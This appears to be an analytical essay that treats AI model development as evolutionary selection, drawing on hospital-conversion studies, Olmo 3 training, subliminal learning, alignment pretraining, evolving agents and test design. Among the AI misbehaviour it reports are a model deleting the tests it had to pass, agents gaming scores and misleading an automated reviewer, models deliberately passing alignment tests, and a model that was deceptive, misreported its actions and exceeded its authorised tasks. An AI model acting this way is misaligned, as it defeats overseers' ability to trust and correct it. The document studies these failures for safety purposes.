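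The productivity figures show that firms change, but a factory can become more efficient every year without changing its core features. Heather Haveman's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (1992) shows more directly that changing a core feature isn't always dangerous, at least when staying the same has become dangerous too. She studied savings and loan associations in California, which had specialised in home mortgages until regulation and interest rates changed sharply. Moving into new lines of business could improve their finances and chances of survival, particularly when the new business built on what they already did well.

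### When a mission conflicts with profit

In Appendix C to the forecast, Kokotajlo imagines a company that sincerely pursues its mission, then spends some years under pressure, succeeding mainly by making profits and getting good publicity. He describes five possible outcomes, which can occur alone or in combination. A charitable hospital whose mission is to treat everyone who needs care can illustrate them.

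1. The mission is replaced. The company announces a new one, or its leaders agree in private that the old one is out of date but keep it for legal reasons or for the sake of publicity. The hospital's board might drop free care from its charter.
2. The mission keeps its wording but changes its meaning. "Everyone who needs care" might come to mean everyone who arrives by ambulance.
3. The company routes around the mission. Kokotajlo's example is a company that grows tenfold, mostly by hiring people for ordinary jobs in product management, law and communications. Nobody rejects the mission, but unusual ways of pursuing it rarely get anywhere. The hospital might simply stop discussing where to open its next free clinic.
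4. People rationalise by changing their beliefs about the facts. The hospital's managers may still want to help the poor, but they now sincerely believe that a profitable heart unit helps them most.
5. The mission stays as it was, because the pressure has no way of changing it. A legal trust might prevent the board from altering the charter, for instance.

Replacing, reinterpreting, routing around and rationalising are all forms of adaptation, because the company changes and survives. Routing around can also involve selection inside the company, because hiring alters the mix of people even if nobody changes their mind. Selection between companies matters most when the mission stays unchanged. A company that keeps a costly mission will tend to lose business to competitors, and the average company in the industry will then care less about such missions, even though no company has given one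 up.

The replicator model suggests that competition could take a very long time to remove a company that spends part of its return on a mission. Suppose two hospital companies start out equal and could both earn 8% a year, but one spends a percentage point of its return on its mission. Its share would take about 236 years to fall from 50% to 10%. A more expensive mission, impatient investors or a hostile takeover would shorten this. Even so, pressure from within the company could affect the mission over several years, long before slow growth would remove the company.

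American hospitals provide some evidence, because non-profit and for-profit hospitals often compete in the same city, and several hundred non-profits have converted to for-profit ownership. A conversion falls between adaptation and selection. The building and most of the staff stay, but the owner's goals change, often because a chain has bought the hospital. This is similar to an AI developer keeping a model's parameters but changing the reward used to train it.

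*Are For-Profit Hospital Conversions Harmful to Patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002) found that after hospitals converted to for-profit ownership, profits rose markedly, while staffing fell and more patients died in the first year or two. The decline in quality was much smaller after that. Hospitals that moved away from for-profit ownership showed no similar decline.

Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) studied a later period, comparing 237 hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 with 631 that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and 0.4 points at the others, but changes in death rates and in the share of poor patients were similar in the two groups. Both studies found that profits rose after conversion, but only the earlier study found harm to patients. Neither study could assign conversions at random, and hospitals that convert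 are often already in financial trouble.

*Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* (Silverman and Skinner, 2004) examines behaviour that outsiders find hard to check. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, pays hospitals more for some diagnoses than for others. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of pneumonia patients given the best-paid diagnosis rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed non-profit, 23 at for-profit hospitals, and 37 at hospitals that converted to for-profit. Non-profits also gave that diagnosis more often where for-profit hospitals had a larger market share. This looks like adaptation, since these non-profits had kept their owners and official missions.

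Mark Duggan's *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000) provides stronger evidence that financial incentives can override a non-profit hospital's mission even if it never becomes for-profit. California began paying hospitals extra for treating large numbers of poor patients. Private non-profit hospitals responded much as for-profit ones did, by attracting the poor patients who had become profitable and leaving the unprofitable ones to public hospitals. The non-profits mostly added the extra money to their financial reserves. If non-profits already respond to money like this, becoming for-profit would change their behavior less, which may be why Joynt and colleagues found no fall in the share of poor patients after hospitals converted.

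The mission may still affect other decisions. Jill Horwitz's *Making Profits and Providing Care* (2005) found that for-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer profitable services such as open-heart surgery, and government hospitals the most likely to offer unprofitable ones such as emergency psychiatric care. Non-profits often fell in between. Helped by tax exemptions and donations, non-profits have held most of the country's hospital beds for decades, so selection has not removed them even where their missions cost money.

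## What do AI developers change between models, and what carries over?

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes more about how it builds its models than the large AI companies do. For Olmo 3, a family of language models, it released the training data, the code and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the work stage by stage. The Olmo 3 models are smaller than the leading commercial models, and the institute doesn't depend on selling them for income, but the stages are probably much the same at a company.

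The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters. Training its reasoning version took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, which would have cost about $2.75 million to rent. Few could build a hundred models at that price and keep the best, so developers make most of their choices using cheaper substitutes.

### From a small test to a release

Developers start work on a new model by training small ones. To try a new filter for web pages, a researcher might train two small models that differ only in the filter, then compare their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Ettinger and colleagues point out that on some tasks small models do no better than guessing, and the differences between their scores are hard to tell from noise.

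Suppose one small model would get 51% of all possible questions right and another would get 50%. If their mistakes are independent, the better model has only about a 62% chance of scoring higher on a test of 500 questions, and about a 92% chance on a test of 10,000. Chance can therefore affect which model a developer chooses, much as genetic drift can affect which variants spread in a small population. The Olmo team reduced this noise by combining the scores of similar tasks and by adding questions to noisy tests or dropping those tests. For tasks that were too hard for small models, it used substitute measures.

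An idea that beats another in a small test can also lose to it at full scale. Suppose recipe A has an error of 2.9 in the small test and recipe B has an error of 3.0, but each doubling of computing power cuts A's error by 3% and B's by 3.5%. B overtakes A after about seven doublings, and a thousandfold increase in computing power is about ten. Developers therefore try to predict how candidates will rank at full size. *MergeMix* (2026), a method for choosing training data, used a model with 8 billion parameters to pick the data mixture for one with 16 billion. It measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the candidates matches their order after real training.

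Developers chose different data for each of Olmo 3's first three training stages. The model trained first on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages and other ordinary sources. It then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, coding and general knowledge, a stage called "midtraining", and after that on long documents. For midtraining, researchers tested individual data sources in quick, separate experiments and then compared whole mixtures. They judged a mixture by the model's benchmark scores and by how well the model responded to later training. The developers also chose the reinforcement-learning tasks, which covered mathematics, code, following instructions and general chat.

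The expensive full-size run produced very few versions to choose from. The team trained the 32-billion-parameter model on its main data once. It then ran midtraining twice in parallel on different data, merged the results by averaging their parameters, and used evaluations to choose the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). *MergeMix* merges more checkpoints, taking the 16 with the best benchmark scores. These are snapshots of one model and closely resemble each other, though a biologist might still call them selected parents.

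Post-training turns this base model into an assistant. The Olmo team first trained it to imitate good answers, then to prefer the better of two answers, and then with reinforcement learning. These stages take little enough compute that the team could run each several times with different settings, which gave it several full-size models to compare.

The headline evaluation of the finished model covers mathematics, reasoning, coding, following instructions, knowledge and chat. The model scored 78.1% on a set of competition problems from 2025, compared with 0.9% for a model of the same size from the previous generation. None of the headline tests checks whether the model is honest when a lie would go unnoticed. The post-training data did address safety by including examples of refusing harmful requests.

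After the evaluation, a developer can release the model, revise it or drop it. The Allen Institute revised its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model by giving it more reinforcement learning, which improved its scores, and released the result as Olmo 3.1. A company would also consider running costs, competitors and safety test results. In the scenario Kokotajlo analyses, the people in charge are racing competitors and will accept Agent-3 unless there is conclusive evidence against it, a standard that would remove only models whose bad goals are obvious.

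### What counts as the individual

Whether the cycle meets Lewontin's three conditions (variation, differential fitness and heredity) depends on what one treats as the individual.

| Unit | What varies | What decides which ones continue | What successors inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A few full-size candidates, mostly from post-training | Benchmark scores, safety tests, cost | Parameters, if training continues from them |
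| Training set-up | Many candidates, mostly tested at small scale | Scores of the models it produces | Everything the developer does not deliberately change |
| Spec | Successive versions, and different companies' documents | Whether the developer likes how the resulting models behave | The text, apart from edits |
| Company | A handful of leading developers | Revenue and investment | Staff, code, routines |

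*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a later model from the same family as Olmo 3, with a new architecture. Its developers kept most of Olmo 3's settings, used the same midtraining data and tried the same post-training recipe, but they doubled the batch size (the number of examples behind each adjustment) in midtraining. Olmo Hybrid is almost a copy of Olmo 3 if the unit is the training set-up, but it has no parent if the unit is the model, because its parameters were trained from scratch.

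The training set-up fits Lewontin's conditions best. Developers try many variants, keep the ones that score well, and build the next set-up from them. Each set-up produces a model, and only the model has goals, which it acquires during training. Similarly, the reward functions in Singh and colleagues' experiments produced agents that learned where to find food. Selection among set-ups can therefore act on goals only if different set-ups reliably lead to different goals and those goals affect the scores.

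If models are the unit of selection, the analogy is weakest on heredity. A popular model may serve millions of people and still have no descendants, because its developer trains the next one from scratch. A company can copy the Spec's text perfectly, but two models trained on the same sentence about honesty may learn different behavior from it, so the goal can change while the text stays the same. Companies meet the conditions for selection about as well as they do in other industries, but there are so few AI companies that luck could easily decide which survive.

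### Parameters, Specs, code and tasks

Reusing parameters is the most direct form of heredity. When a developer continues training an old model, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, whatever the new training does not change carries over, including goals that nobody has noticed. A new architecture usually prevents this reuse because the old parameters do not fit it.

Human raters may follow the Spec when they score a new model's answers, or an AI model may read the Spec and do the scoring. In Kokotajlo's account, the AI grader may be a model of the previous generation. If that grader accepts misleading but literally true statements as honest, the new model can learn the same interpretation of "honest" without inheriting any of the grader's parameters.

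Code and tasks work in a similar way. The software-repair model described at the start deleted the tests it was supposed to pass. If its developer discards the model but reuses the tasks unchanged, the next model may learn to delete tests too, just as a rat's offspring would learn to want the bins behind the same restaurant. This counts as heredity in Lewontin's broad sense, but it lasts only while the surroundings stay the same, and a developer can end it at once by fixing the tasks.

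### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one model (the student) partly on text that another model (the teacher) wrote, which is called distillation. Olmo 3's training data includes step-by-step reasoning that other models generated. In Kokotajlo's scenario, Agent-3 trains on logs of its earlier versions doing research.

One would expect a student to learn only what the text contains. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that it can learn more, and they named the effect subliminal learning. *Nature* published a later version of their paper in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

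1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They train the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student many times about its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

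Their explanation depends on the two models' starting parameters. A liking for cats changes the teacher's internal workings, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. When the student trains on those numbers, gradient descent moves its parameters in a direction aligned with the teacher's change. If both models started from the same parameters, that direction also leads towards liking cats. If the student started from different parameters, training on the same numbers may adjust them quite differently. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random parameters.

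*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests of this limit in which Qwen and an Olmo model were each other's teachers and the favourite animals were cats, dogs and tigers. The preferences did not transfer in either direction. For example, after training on numbers from a Qwen model that favoured cats, the Olmo model chose cats 1.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% before.

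Tang, Anand and Paulo found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) that the limit is not absolute. They used small Pythia and OLMo models without post-training and ran many combinations of training settings. For each pairing, they counted the students that chose the teacher's favourite animal more often than every control student did. The control students were trained on numbers from a teacher with no such preference.

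| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

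Transfer between different models happens, but it is usually much weaker. The strongest cases between different Pythia models often came after the student had trained for so long that it got worse at ordinary language.

The difference between related and unrelated models can disappear when the student gets more information from the teacher. In one newer form of distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Among the Pythia models they compared, sharing starting parameters gave no consistent advantage. This transfer is easier to explain than the one in the experiment with numbers, because the student receives the teacher's probability for the word "bear" even in text without any bears. In a version of the method that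 used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing the animal names cut the transfer sharply but did not always eliminate it.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues studied LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters fixed and training a small addition to them. In their experiments, subliminal learning depended on the size of that addition and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on context. A Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the conversation opened with the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them. Tang and colleagues did find subliminal learning when they trained all the parameters, but in a much smaller model, so both results may be right.

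The riskiest case for a developer is a student model that starts from the same parameters as its teacher, which is common when a company builds a new version of its own model. Reading the training data may not reveal a hidden trait. According to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), such traits have passed through faithful paraphrases and even through text whose meaning contradicted the trait.

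It is less clear whether any of this amounts to inheriting a goal. Most of the detailed experiments concern favourite animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that if the teacher loves owls, a student that mentions owls may have picked up the love of owls or just the idea of them. A preference that fades when the opening instructions change would also be a poor basis for goals that persist from model to model.

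### Text about AI

People write about how AI models behave, and developers train later models on that writing. A newspaper story about one company's deceptive chatbot can therefore affect other companies' models.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different text. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI. For two others, they added invented articles, stories and papers in which AIs faced high-stakes choices, behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown. One set of scenarios, based on articles about AI safety, resembled situations in the invented documents, while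 the other, based on textbooks, covered topics the documents did not.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples made far more difference than bad ones. They also worked on scenarios that the added documents did not cover, where bad examples had no effect. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit even when they added the good examples only near the end of training, so a developer could use this method on an existing base model.

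All the models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, while the model trained on ordinary text did so 34% of the time. So the effects of early training can survive identical post-training. But the model trained on extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. If they are right, training on more stories about dangerous AI would not necessarily make a model more dangerous.

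In one of the article scenarios, taken from AI 2027, a model designing its successor must decide whether to make the successor loyal to the developer's specification or to the model's own values. If AIs come to do that work, their choice would greatly affect what later models inherit.

These results are about what small models pick in a two-option quiz. The models were too weak for realistic tests in which they act over many steps, and their post-training did not include reinforcement learning, which companies now use heavily. With the good examples, average scores on seven capability benchmarks also fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so part of that drop may be chance, but a developer selecting on these scores alone would have kept the model that made worse choices.

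### Copying between companies

Animals inherit almost everything from their parents, whereas AI developers borrow freely from each other. Tice and colleagues, for example, took their post-training data from Olmo 3 and generated the invented documents with models from the Allen Institute, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Google and others. Any tendencies of those models that shaped the documents could pass to the new models.

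A company can also build a model from another company's parameters. The models that Ettinger and colleagues compare with Olmo 3 include a version of Alibaba's Qwen that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the output of its own model, R1. This version descends from both Qwen and R1. Subliminal learning from R1's text should be weak because R1 and Qwen started from different parameters, but the new model inherited Qwen's tendencies along with its parameters.

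Companies that keep their models secret still publish some methods, and their employees change jobs. Companies therefore copy one another, which weakens selection between them, as it does in other industries. If every developer used the same tasks with the same flaw, competition between them could not remove the flaw.

### Programs that evolve

Some developers now use evolution as a working method. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, evolves computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop in which a language model "mutates" some of the better programs by rewriting parts of them, the evaluator scores the results, and the system repeats this many times.

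According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve returns only correct programs with high scores to its database. If it kept only the highest-scoring programs, they might soon all be variations on one idea. To avoid this, it can let separate groups evolve on "islands", or keep good programs of different lengths and complexity.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the AlphaEvolve system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in the software that trains Gemini, Google's main language model. This made that piece of software 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it slightly sped up the production of its own successors. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previously known method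 for that case, and improved on the best previously known solutions to about a fifth of more than 50 open mathematical problems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips.

These are Google's own reports, but the measures are unusually clear because a program either multiplies matrices correctly or does not. The measures also have little to do with goals. Faster multiplication gives the same answer as slower multiplication, so Gemini's goals should not change.

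The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to evolving an agent. It started with a single coding agent, which was a language model plus the code that gives it instructions and tools. The agent could rewrite that code, including the parts it used for rewriting, but the language model never changed.

In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and programs it into a copy of itself. Unlike a biological mutation, the change is a response to a need. The new agent then tries 10 real programming tasks, and more if it does well, which limits testing of unpromising candidates. The archive keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, however low its score.

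Agents differ in fitness because the system picks some as parents more often. An agent's chance of being picked is roughly proportional to its score and falls with the number of offspring it already has. An agent that scores 30% and has one offspring, for example, is more than twice as likely to be picked as one that scores 40% and has three. This lets the search return to lines it has seldom used. Two ancestors of the best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, and a search that accepted only improvements would have dropped that lineage.

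After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, while the original solved 20%. On Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two simpler versions of the system did worse. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon slowed. The other had no archive and always built on the latest agent, so one bad change held back all later agents.

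The improvements also carried over to a newer language model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and retested both agents, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. Code that a developer wraps around a model can therefore be inherited separately from the model's parameters.

Later systems have changed what gets selected and what can vary. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is, so selection acts on the lineage rather than the single agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed rule for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems such as Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

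Every agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine used the same unchanging language model, so any goals stored in its parameters were identical throughout the population. Selection could act only on instructions, tools and working habits. Zhang and colleagues hope that later versions will also change how the language model is trained. Goals could then differ between agents, and programming scores would determine which goals spread unless someone also tested for the goals themselves.

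## How much can choosing between models shape their goals?

Suppose a developer trains 64 models with different settings, tests them all and keeps the best. We can measure in bits how much this choice can achieve, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Six such questions can single out one model among 64, because each answer halves the number that remain. Keeping one of N candidates supplies at most log₂ N bits, and fewer if the developer could have guessed the winner beforehand.

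Each further bit of selection doubles the number of models a developer has to train. Olmo 3's larger reasoning model cost $2.75 million to train. At that price, the 64 runs needed for six bits would cost $176 million, and a seventh bit would cost another $176 million. Twenty bits would take about a million runs.

A single training run supplies far more information than choosing between models does. In reinforcement learning, each scored attempt at a task provides about one bit, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million bits in total. Training on ordinary text supplies even more, because the model learns from every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the training text of GPT-4, a 2023 model, at about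 10 trillion tokens, and the model's capacity at about 3 bits per token.

Developers also make many choices between small test models, which take little compute. A thousand experiments that each compare two settings could supply up to 1,000 bits, and the bits add up across generations of models. The total is still tiny compared with 5.3 million bits, and most of the choices concern capability rather than goals.

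### Why a few bits can matter

The number of bits in a choice depends on how many alternatives it distinguishes, not on how much they differ. For the company whose software-repair model deleted the tests it was supposed to pass, whether the next model can edit the tests is a yes-or-no choice, so it takes one bit. But that bit determines whether millions of later updates reinforce repairing programs or deleting tests. The same is true of a choice between two reward functions.

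Two papers on picking the best of several answers from a language model give more exact limits, and their mathematics also applies to picking the best of several independently trained models. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a tighter upper limit on how far the choice shifts the odds of each possible result. For n candidates, the limit is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 4.6 bits when n is 64. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true shift can be much smaller. If the candidates come in only two equally common kinds, it cannot exceed one bit, however many candidates there are. So if half of all candidate models were honest and the developer could tell which, a shift of one bit would be enough to get an honest model.

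Training raises a similar puzzle. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why reinforcement learning succeeds with language models even though an attempt hundreds of thousands of tokens long may receive only a single score, often just pass or fail. Some people argue that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviour the model has learned from text. If they are right, a few bits can have a large effect because they select among existing behaviours rather than build new ones.

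The effect on goals also depends on what the developer selects for. Suppose honesty follows a bell curve among the 64 models. The most honest one would typically be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. If the developer instead picks the best programmer, and the correlation between programming and honesty is 0.1, the chosen model's expected honesty is only 0.23 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of −0.2, it is almost half a standard deviation below the mean.

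Choosing the model with the best score also selects partly for luck, since noise probably raised that score. Russo and Zou (2015) proved in *How much does your data exploration overfit?* that choosing among N candidates inflates the winner's score by at most σ√(2 ln N) on average, where σ measures the noise in each score. For 64 models and 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions, the limit is about 4.6 percentage points, so luck could explain a lead of only three points over the average.

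### Two lines of models

Price's equation separates the effect of choosing between models from the effect of changing them. Suppose a developer has model A, which is honest 90% of the time, and model B, which is honest 60% of the time but is the better programmer. The developer builds one successor from A and three from B.

The two originals have an average honesty of 0.75. If every successor is exactly as honest as its parent, the four successors average (0.9 + 3 × 0.6)/4 = 0.675. In the equation, the covariance between honesty and number of successors is −0.15, and dividing it by the average number of successors, 2, gives a selection term of −0.075.

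Suppose the developer also retrains each successor, which raises its honesty by 0.1. The transmission term is then +0.1, and the new average is 0.775. The models have become more honest on average even though the developer favoured the less honest line. Any improvement above 0.075 would have outweighed the effect of that choice.

Selection also has less effect as the models become more alike. If B's line keeps leaving three times as many successors and nobody retrains them, average honesty falls to 0.63 in the next generation and then approaches 0.6, B's own level, as nearly every model comes to descend from B. Selection alone can't lower it further, but retraining can. If careless raters reward confident claims of success, retraining might lower honesty by 0.1 in every successor, and the first new generation would average 0.575, lower than either original model.

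So training can outweigh selection in either direction. This affects the comparison with evolution, because much of what Kokotajlo calls not-so-local modification belongs in the transmission term. A developer that notices dishonesty and rewrites the reward changes what successors are like, whether or not it also changes which models get successors. Unlike mutation, a developer can aim its changes at a fault it has noticed.

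### Faults that a test misses

Suppose 75% of candidate models are sound, 20% have a fault that a test can usually detect, and 5% have a fault that the test can't detect. The test rejects 90% of the models with detectable faults and 5% of all the others by mistake. For 10,000 candidates, the result is as follows.

| Kind of model | Candidates | Models that pass | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
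| Sound | 7,500 | 7,125 | 91.3% |
| Visible fault | 2,000 | 200 | 2.6% |
| Hidden fault | 500 | 475 | 6.1% |

The test is worth having, since a model that passes is much more likely to be sound than one picked at random. But models with hidden faults make up 6.1% of those that pass, up from 5% before the test, because the test removed so many models with visible faults. Among faulty models, the share with hidden faults rose from one in five to seven in ten. Even if the test caught every visible fault, models with hidden faults would still pass, and they would make up 6.25% of the models that did.

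These rates are invented, and a developer would need the real ones to interpret its own results. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different if the test catches 60% of faults than if it catches 99%.

The example fits an exchange that followed Kokotajlo's forecast, in which a reader argued that predictions about AI goals have to account for researchers who study their models and change the training. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward, is a likely result of reinforcement learning. But many forms are easy to notice, and companies want to fix them because a model that cheats on its tasks is less useful. A drive to gain power or resources might be harder to notice, and companies would have less incentive to correct it.

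Kokotajlo agreed but at first replied that this was outside the scope of the forecast, which was meant to establish what would happen by default, before considering how safety teams might respond. After talking to Lifland, he added that this was too simple, because in practice the forecast was partly about the researchers' corrections too. I think the reader's point is one of the more useful predictions to come out of the comparison. Correction should change the mix of faults, leaving behind those that are hard to see or easy to tolerate.

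### Choosing by a test and training on it

A developer can use a test to decide which finished models to keep, or it can make the test part of the reward. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why making it part of the reward makes the test unreliable faster. Suppose only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developer wants. Suppose also that 90% of aligned models pass the test, as do 10% of misaligned ones.

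Suppose the developer throws away every model that fails and tries another idea. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. The developer will need between five and six attempts on average to get a model that passes.

If the developer instead penalises failure during training, gradient descent changes the model in whatever small steps work until it passes. A misaligned model that needs only a slight change to pass will probably get that change and stay misaligned. Nearly every model then passes, so passing is hardly evidence of alignment, and the chance that the model is aligned stays at about 10%.

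The post compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers in the street to translate a sentence. The first who can do it probably speaks French. But if you put up a poster around the corner announcing the question and a large prize, people will look up the answer first.

Choosing between finished models doesn't change them, so the test stays accurate. In practice, developers also use the scores of earlier models to decide what to try next. If they do this often enough, they can end up with models that do better on the test than on what it is meant to measure.

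*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, objects that training on a test may also make more models aligned. If training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than the 50% it got by selection, even if the test no longer distinguished aligned models from misaligned ones. This seems most plausible early in training, before a model can work out how to fake the answers.

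The reply also questions whether different training ideas succeed or fail independently, since they often come from the same people and share the same assumptions. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. A developer that keeps trying until something passes will get a pass either way, so its chance of an aligned model is still only 10%. A long run of failures should make the developer doubt all of the ideas, including the one that finally passed.

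Some misaligned models may also pass tests on purpose. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that tests before release can expose an AI that simply seeks reward, for instance by rewarding an obvious breach of the Spec. An AI that wants to be released to pursue some later aim has a reason to decline the reward. Testing can therefore favour both the intended goals and competent deception. The size of the second effect depends on whether the AI can recognise a test and whether researchers can examine more than its behaviour.

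### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for better training methods. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten faults in small open models, including deception, reward hacking and power-seeking. Five agents at a time worked on one fault. Each proposed a method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, received the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Gradient descent modified the models locally, through small changes to their weights, while the agents made less local modifications by changing the training method.

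For each fault, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, a method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one it closed, so going from 60% to 90% scored three-quarters. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and hid one more benchmark from the agents.

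For each of the ten faults, the top method beat the original model on the secret benchmark. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all comparisons they reduced the fault in longer simulated conversations. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement carried over poorly. Varied tests seem to have made it harder to score well without changing the behaviour more broadly.

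The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents' method closed 85% of the gap and the human idea closed 20%. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Picking the best of 150 provides at most 7.2 bits of information, and as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, some of that will have gone to selecting lucky scores rather than better methods.

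A few agents tried to exploit that luck. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. Other agents made their training data imitate a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and it did so by repeating a method that already worked and getting a lucky score.

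Power-seeking was visible in this study because someone had written tests for it. The reader who expected companies to correct reward hacking more readily may still be right about subtler cases, especially in models much more capable than the 3-billion-parameter model the agents worked on. Without a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. The researchers also did not check whether extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, in the next round of training, would undo the gains.

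*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a related problem in research that people find hard to judge. Even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to sabotage it, their work could contain errors that neither they nor the humans notice, leaving the developer confident in a misaligned model.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% in an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The 65% is probably a little too high, because the best solution was chosen using the same audit. Even so, a modest amount of selection was enough to find a small set of examples that changed the model's behaviour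 considerably.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to exceed its authorized tasks without asking first.

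According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model was also less prone to "laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard. A model that persists longer at hard tasks may also be more likely to ignore a limit, so the two changes could be connected, though the test results alone can't establish that.

The decision is a clear example of a developer rejecting a capable model for its behavior before customers could choose it. It also shows that alignment tests can catch serious faults in a leading model, at least when the model doesn't hide them well enough. Because the choice was only whether to release the model, it supplied at most one bit of information.

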